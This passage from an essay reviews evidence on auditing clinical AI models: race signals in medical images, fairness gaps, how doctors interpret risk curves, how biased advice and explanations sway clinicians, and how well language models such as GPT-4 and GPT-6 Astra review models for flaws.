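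Gichoya's team could not identify the signal. Some later work suggests that it comes largely from how hospitals make the images and which patients they image. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites a finding that the distribution of brightness values can reveal race without any of the shapes in the image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and generalised poorly. Its experiments suggest that the networks predicted race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

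*RadDiff* (2026) also attributes race prediction from X-rays mostly to non-biological differences. It used software to describe in words the differences between X-rays that a classifier confidently labelled as coming from white patients and those it labelled as coming from Asian patients. This is weaker evidence, because the classifier may not have used the differences that the software described.

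### Whether disease models rely on race

Gichoya and colleagues warned that the ability to recognise race creates an enormous risk for medical imaging models. But a network trained to recognise race does not show what a network trained to recognise disease relies on, and later studies have reached different conclusions.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* provides the strongest evidence that models rely on patients' characteristics. It examined 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Models that encoded these characteristics more strongly also had larger differences in error rates between groups, with a correlation of 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs. Models that used race as a shortcut would be expected to show this correlation, but it could also arise if the training method affected encoding and fairness separately.

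The study also tested the models at other hospitals, where those that encoded less about patients' characteristics tended to remain fairer. Choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital, in Boston, was less reliable. For 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

Other results suggest that models rely only weakly on race. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction* (2024) tested models that estimate breast density. Race was about equally easy to predict from their activations (AUC 0.79 to 0.83) whether or not their training data included different racial groups. A model cannot learn race as a shortcut from data in which race does not vary, so encoding race is not evidence of a shortcut here.

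Glocker and colleagues took chest X-ray models trained at two hospitals and tested each on the other hospital's patients. The hospitals' patients differed in age, race and rate of disease, yet the gaps in error rates depended mainly on which patients the team tested, not on where the model had been trained. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reviews this work and concludes that disease models used race as a shortcut "only to a minor degree, if at all".

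*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 299 chest X-ray models on patients from two hospitals. None had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups at either hospital. But with the same decision threshold for all patients, the false-positive rate differed significantly between the groups in 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other.

For example, suppose that healthy patients' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.50 in group A and from 0.05 to 0.55 in group B, and that ill patients in group B also score 0.05 higher than those in group A. The model ranks patients equally well within each group, so the AUCs are the same. But at a threshold of 0.40, it falsely flags 20% of healthy patients in group A and 30% in group B.

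Equal AUCs do not rule out reliance on race, since a model that added 0.05 to the score of everyone in group B would produce equal AUCs but different error rates. Differences in age or illness between the groups could also produce this pattern. The evidence so far suggests that chest X-ray models rely weakly on race, but the differences in error rates matter to patients whatever their cause, and clinicians could not find them by looking at X-rays or heatmaps.

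### How doctors read risk curves

When a fault is visible, clinicians still have to recognise it. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested whether they do with 12 doctors at a German university hospital. After a ten-minute video, each doctor reviewed eight terms from a GAM that predicted deaths in intensive care. Four were curves for single features and four were grids for pairs of features. The researchers chose two of each type because they contradicted medical knowledge.

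The doctors read the plots fairly well, correctly judging 83% of yes/no statements about them, compared with 50% for guessing. Specialists scored 89% and junior doctors 78%. The typical doctor felt "certain" of understanding the plots, so some were probably overconfident.

The doctors agreed about as often as chance would produce on which plots the model should keep. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10), on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Hegselmann and colleagues explain that some doctors kept most plots and intended to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only those that matched their medical knowledge.

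The study was small, and the doctors could only keep or reject each plot, not edit it. They might have agreed with each other more often if they had seen how many patients each part of a curve represented and how uncertain it was. Even so, a developer who asked one of these doctors to approve the model could have got a very different model by asking another. The researchers who chose the plots also found it hard to decide which ones contradicted medical knowledge.

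### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

A clinician may also have to notice a fault while treating a patient. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this in a randomised trial. In an online survey, 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice they saw came from deliberately biased models, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Half also saw heatmaps, and those from the biased models highlighted areas that had little to do with the diagnosis.

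Without advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Biased advice lowered this by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when it came with heatmaps. The difference of about two points could be due to chance. Most of the drop in accuracy remained even though the heatmaps contained a visible warning.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared people with different levels of expertise. They asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles, and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose a wider range of skin conditions. Participants saw the AI's prediction alone, or with a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

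Written explanations made the public more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong:

| What the public saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

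Wrong predictions made almost no difference to the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise. But without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. The clinicians in the 2023 trial started at 73.0%, so their accuracy could drop much more. Better evidence that expertise helps is that 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task.

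The order of the steps may matter too. When physicians saw the AI's answer and its written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. Each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions, so this measure is imprecise, but asking clinicians for their own judgement first is an easy precaution. In a review of risk curves, doctors could sketch the shape they expect before seeing the model's.

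### Stories that fit any curve

A person who knows medicine can think of a reason for almost any risk curve, which can make a fault look acceptable. If predicted risk falls at very high values, they might suggest that the sickest patients received better treatment, and if it rises, that the illness is more severe.

In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to list the surprises in a pneumonia model without showing it any model. GPT-3.5 invented five, including a lower death rate among smokers, and gave a reason to investigate each one. GPT-4, given the same request, replied that it had no graphs to examine.

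Experts are also prone to this problem. A Google panel that reviewed edited X-rays expected more Black patients among those imaged in bed, but the records showed the opposite. An explanation is more credible if it predicts something the reviewer has not yet seen. The dialysis explanation for the fall in risk at high creatinine passed such a test when treatment records showed more dialysis at high values. Developers could also add a few upside-down curves to the set that reviewers see. If reviewers explain those equally well, their explanations are not evidence that the real curves are sound.

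### Language models as reviewers

Language models can process many more curves than a doctor has time to read. Lengerich and colleagues gave GPT-4 each curve of a pneumonia model as text, listing the ranges of values with their scores and confidence intervals, and asked for the most surprising features. GPT-4 flagged albumin levels below zero, which are impossible, and falls in risk at very high heart rates and very high levels of sodium and creatinine.

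GPT-4's judgement was less reliable than this suggests. It flagged the fall in risk with rising blood pressure as surprising, although low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in pneumonia. Its list of the most surprising features also left out asthma, the best-known fault in these records.

GPT-4 also calculated an 82-year-old patient's risk of dying as 57.2%, because it converted the age curve's value of 0.29 directly into a probability without adding the model's constant. About 11% of the patients in these records died, so the correct risk for an otherwise average patient of that age is about 14%. The researchers marked GPT-4's answer as correct, which shows that specialists can misread a curve too.

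GPT-4 is now an old model. In November 2026, Liu and Yang tested GPT-6 Astra on models trained on data from 11,749 stroke patients (*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*). They planted one flaw in each of 24 models and mixed these with 8 sound ones. Each flaw was an underestimated risk for one group of patients, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden step in risk. GPT-6 Astra could enter data for invented patients and read the predictions, but it could not see inside the models.

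GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and listed it first in 68 of those. It recognised a reversed risk factor in 21 of 24 runs, which required knowing which way the effect should go, and it had no list of established risk factors to consult. A script written to look for the three kinds of planted flaw found all 24, but the researchers had given it that list of risk factors. The prompt also told GPT-6 Astra which three kinds of flaw to look for, so the test does not show how well it would find a kind it was not told to expect.

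False alarms were the main weakness. GPT-6 Astra reported an average of 17.3 problems per run on a sound model. Of all its reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance, mostly because the problem was real but small. Its claims that an effect contradicted medical knowledge failed more often. Of the 113 that could be checked, 22 passed. At least 21 of those were reversals the researchers had planted, so at most one other such claim passed.

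Liu and Yang also asked GPT-6 Astra for unexpected relationships that might be true of patients. It proposed 601 from the sound models, and 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of features. An ordinary statistical scan produced a shorter list, and 28% of those relationships held. After the researchers discarded proposals that failed a check on the training data, the two methods did about equally well (33% and 30%).

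Neither study compared the language model with clinicians reviewing the same models. The flaws in the models Liu and Yang tested were mathematical changes to a model's output, whereas the asthma rule came from real differences in treatment. Checking the model against later patients would not expose a fault like the asthma rule if those patients were treated the same way as the earlier ones. Language models are already useful for suggesting possible problems, as long as a program checks each one against the model. The evidence that they can judge which true patterns are unsafe to use is much weaker.

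### Dividing the work

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that several groups may have missed the fault in the cost-based program. Data scientists may not have realised how much unequal access to care affects costs. Compliance teams may not have known how to test for unfairness, and doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect too little treatment. This explanation is made in hindsight, but it fits the other evidence, since one person rarely has all the knowledge needed to judge a model.

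Before anyone reviews an explanation, the hospital needs to write down who will use the model, when, and for what decision. Otherwise two doctors may disagree about whether the model should rely on a pacemaker simply because one thinks the model measures the heart and the other thinks it predicts heart failure.

Data scientists can then establish what the model relies on, and how much, by altering inputs and comparing error rates between groups at the threshold the hospital will use. They must also look for signals that people cannot see, such as those that reveal race. When they show clinicians a curve, they should include the uncertainty and the number of patients behind each part of the curve.

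People who know how the data were recorded can explain where a pattern might come from. A radiographer knows which patients have their X-rays taken in bed, a nurse knows when staff leave a field blank, and a medical coder knows that some diagnoses enter the record only after discharge. Billing staff could have explained that costs reflect the care patients received rather than the care they needed. Audit teams can easily leave these people out because they are neither doctors nor programmers.

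Clinicians are best placed to judge whether a dependence is valid for the stated use, and whether a missed case would do more harm than a false alarm. Because the German doctors agreed so little, several clinicians should make these judgments independently and write down their reasons before discussing them.

Assessing a fall in predicted risk at very high creatinine would require three kinds of expertise. A data scientist would check whether the fall is due to chance or the fitting method. A dialysis nurse could say which of these patients were already having regular dialysis when they arrived, and how the record shows it. An intensive-care doctor would then decide whether the model can safely rank the risk of a new patient whose kidneys have just failed.
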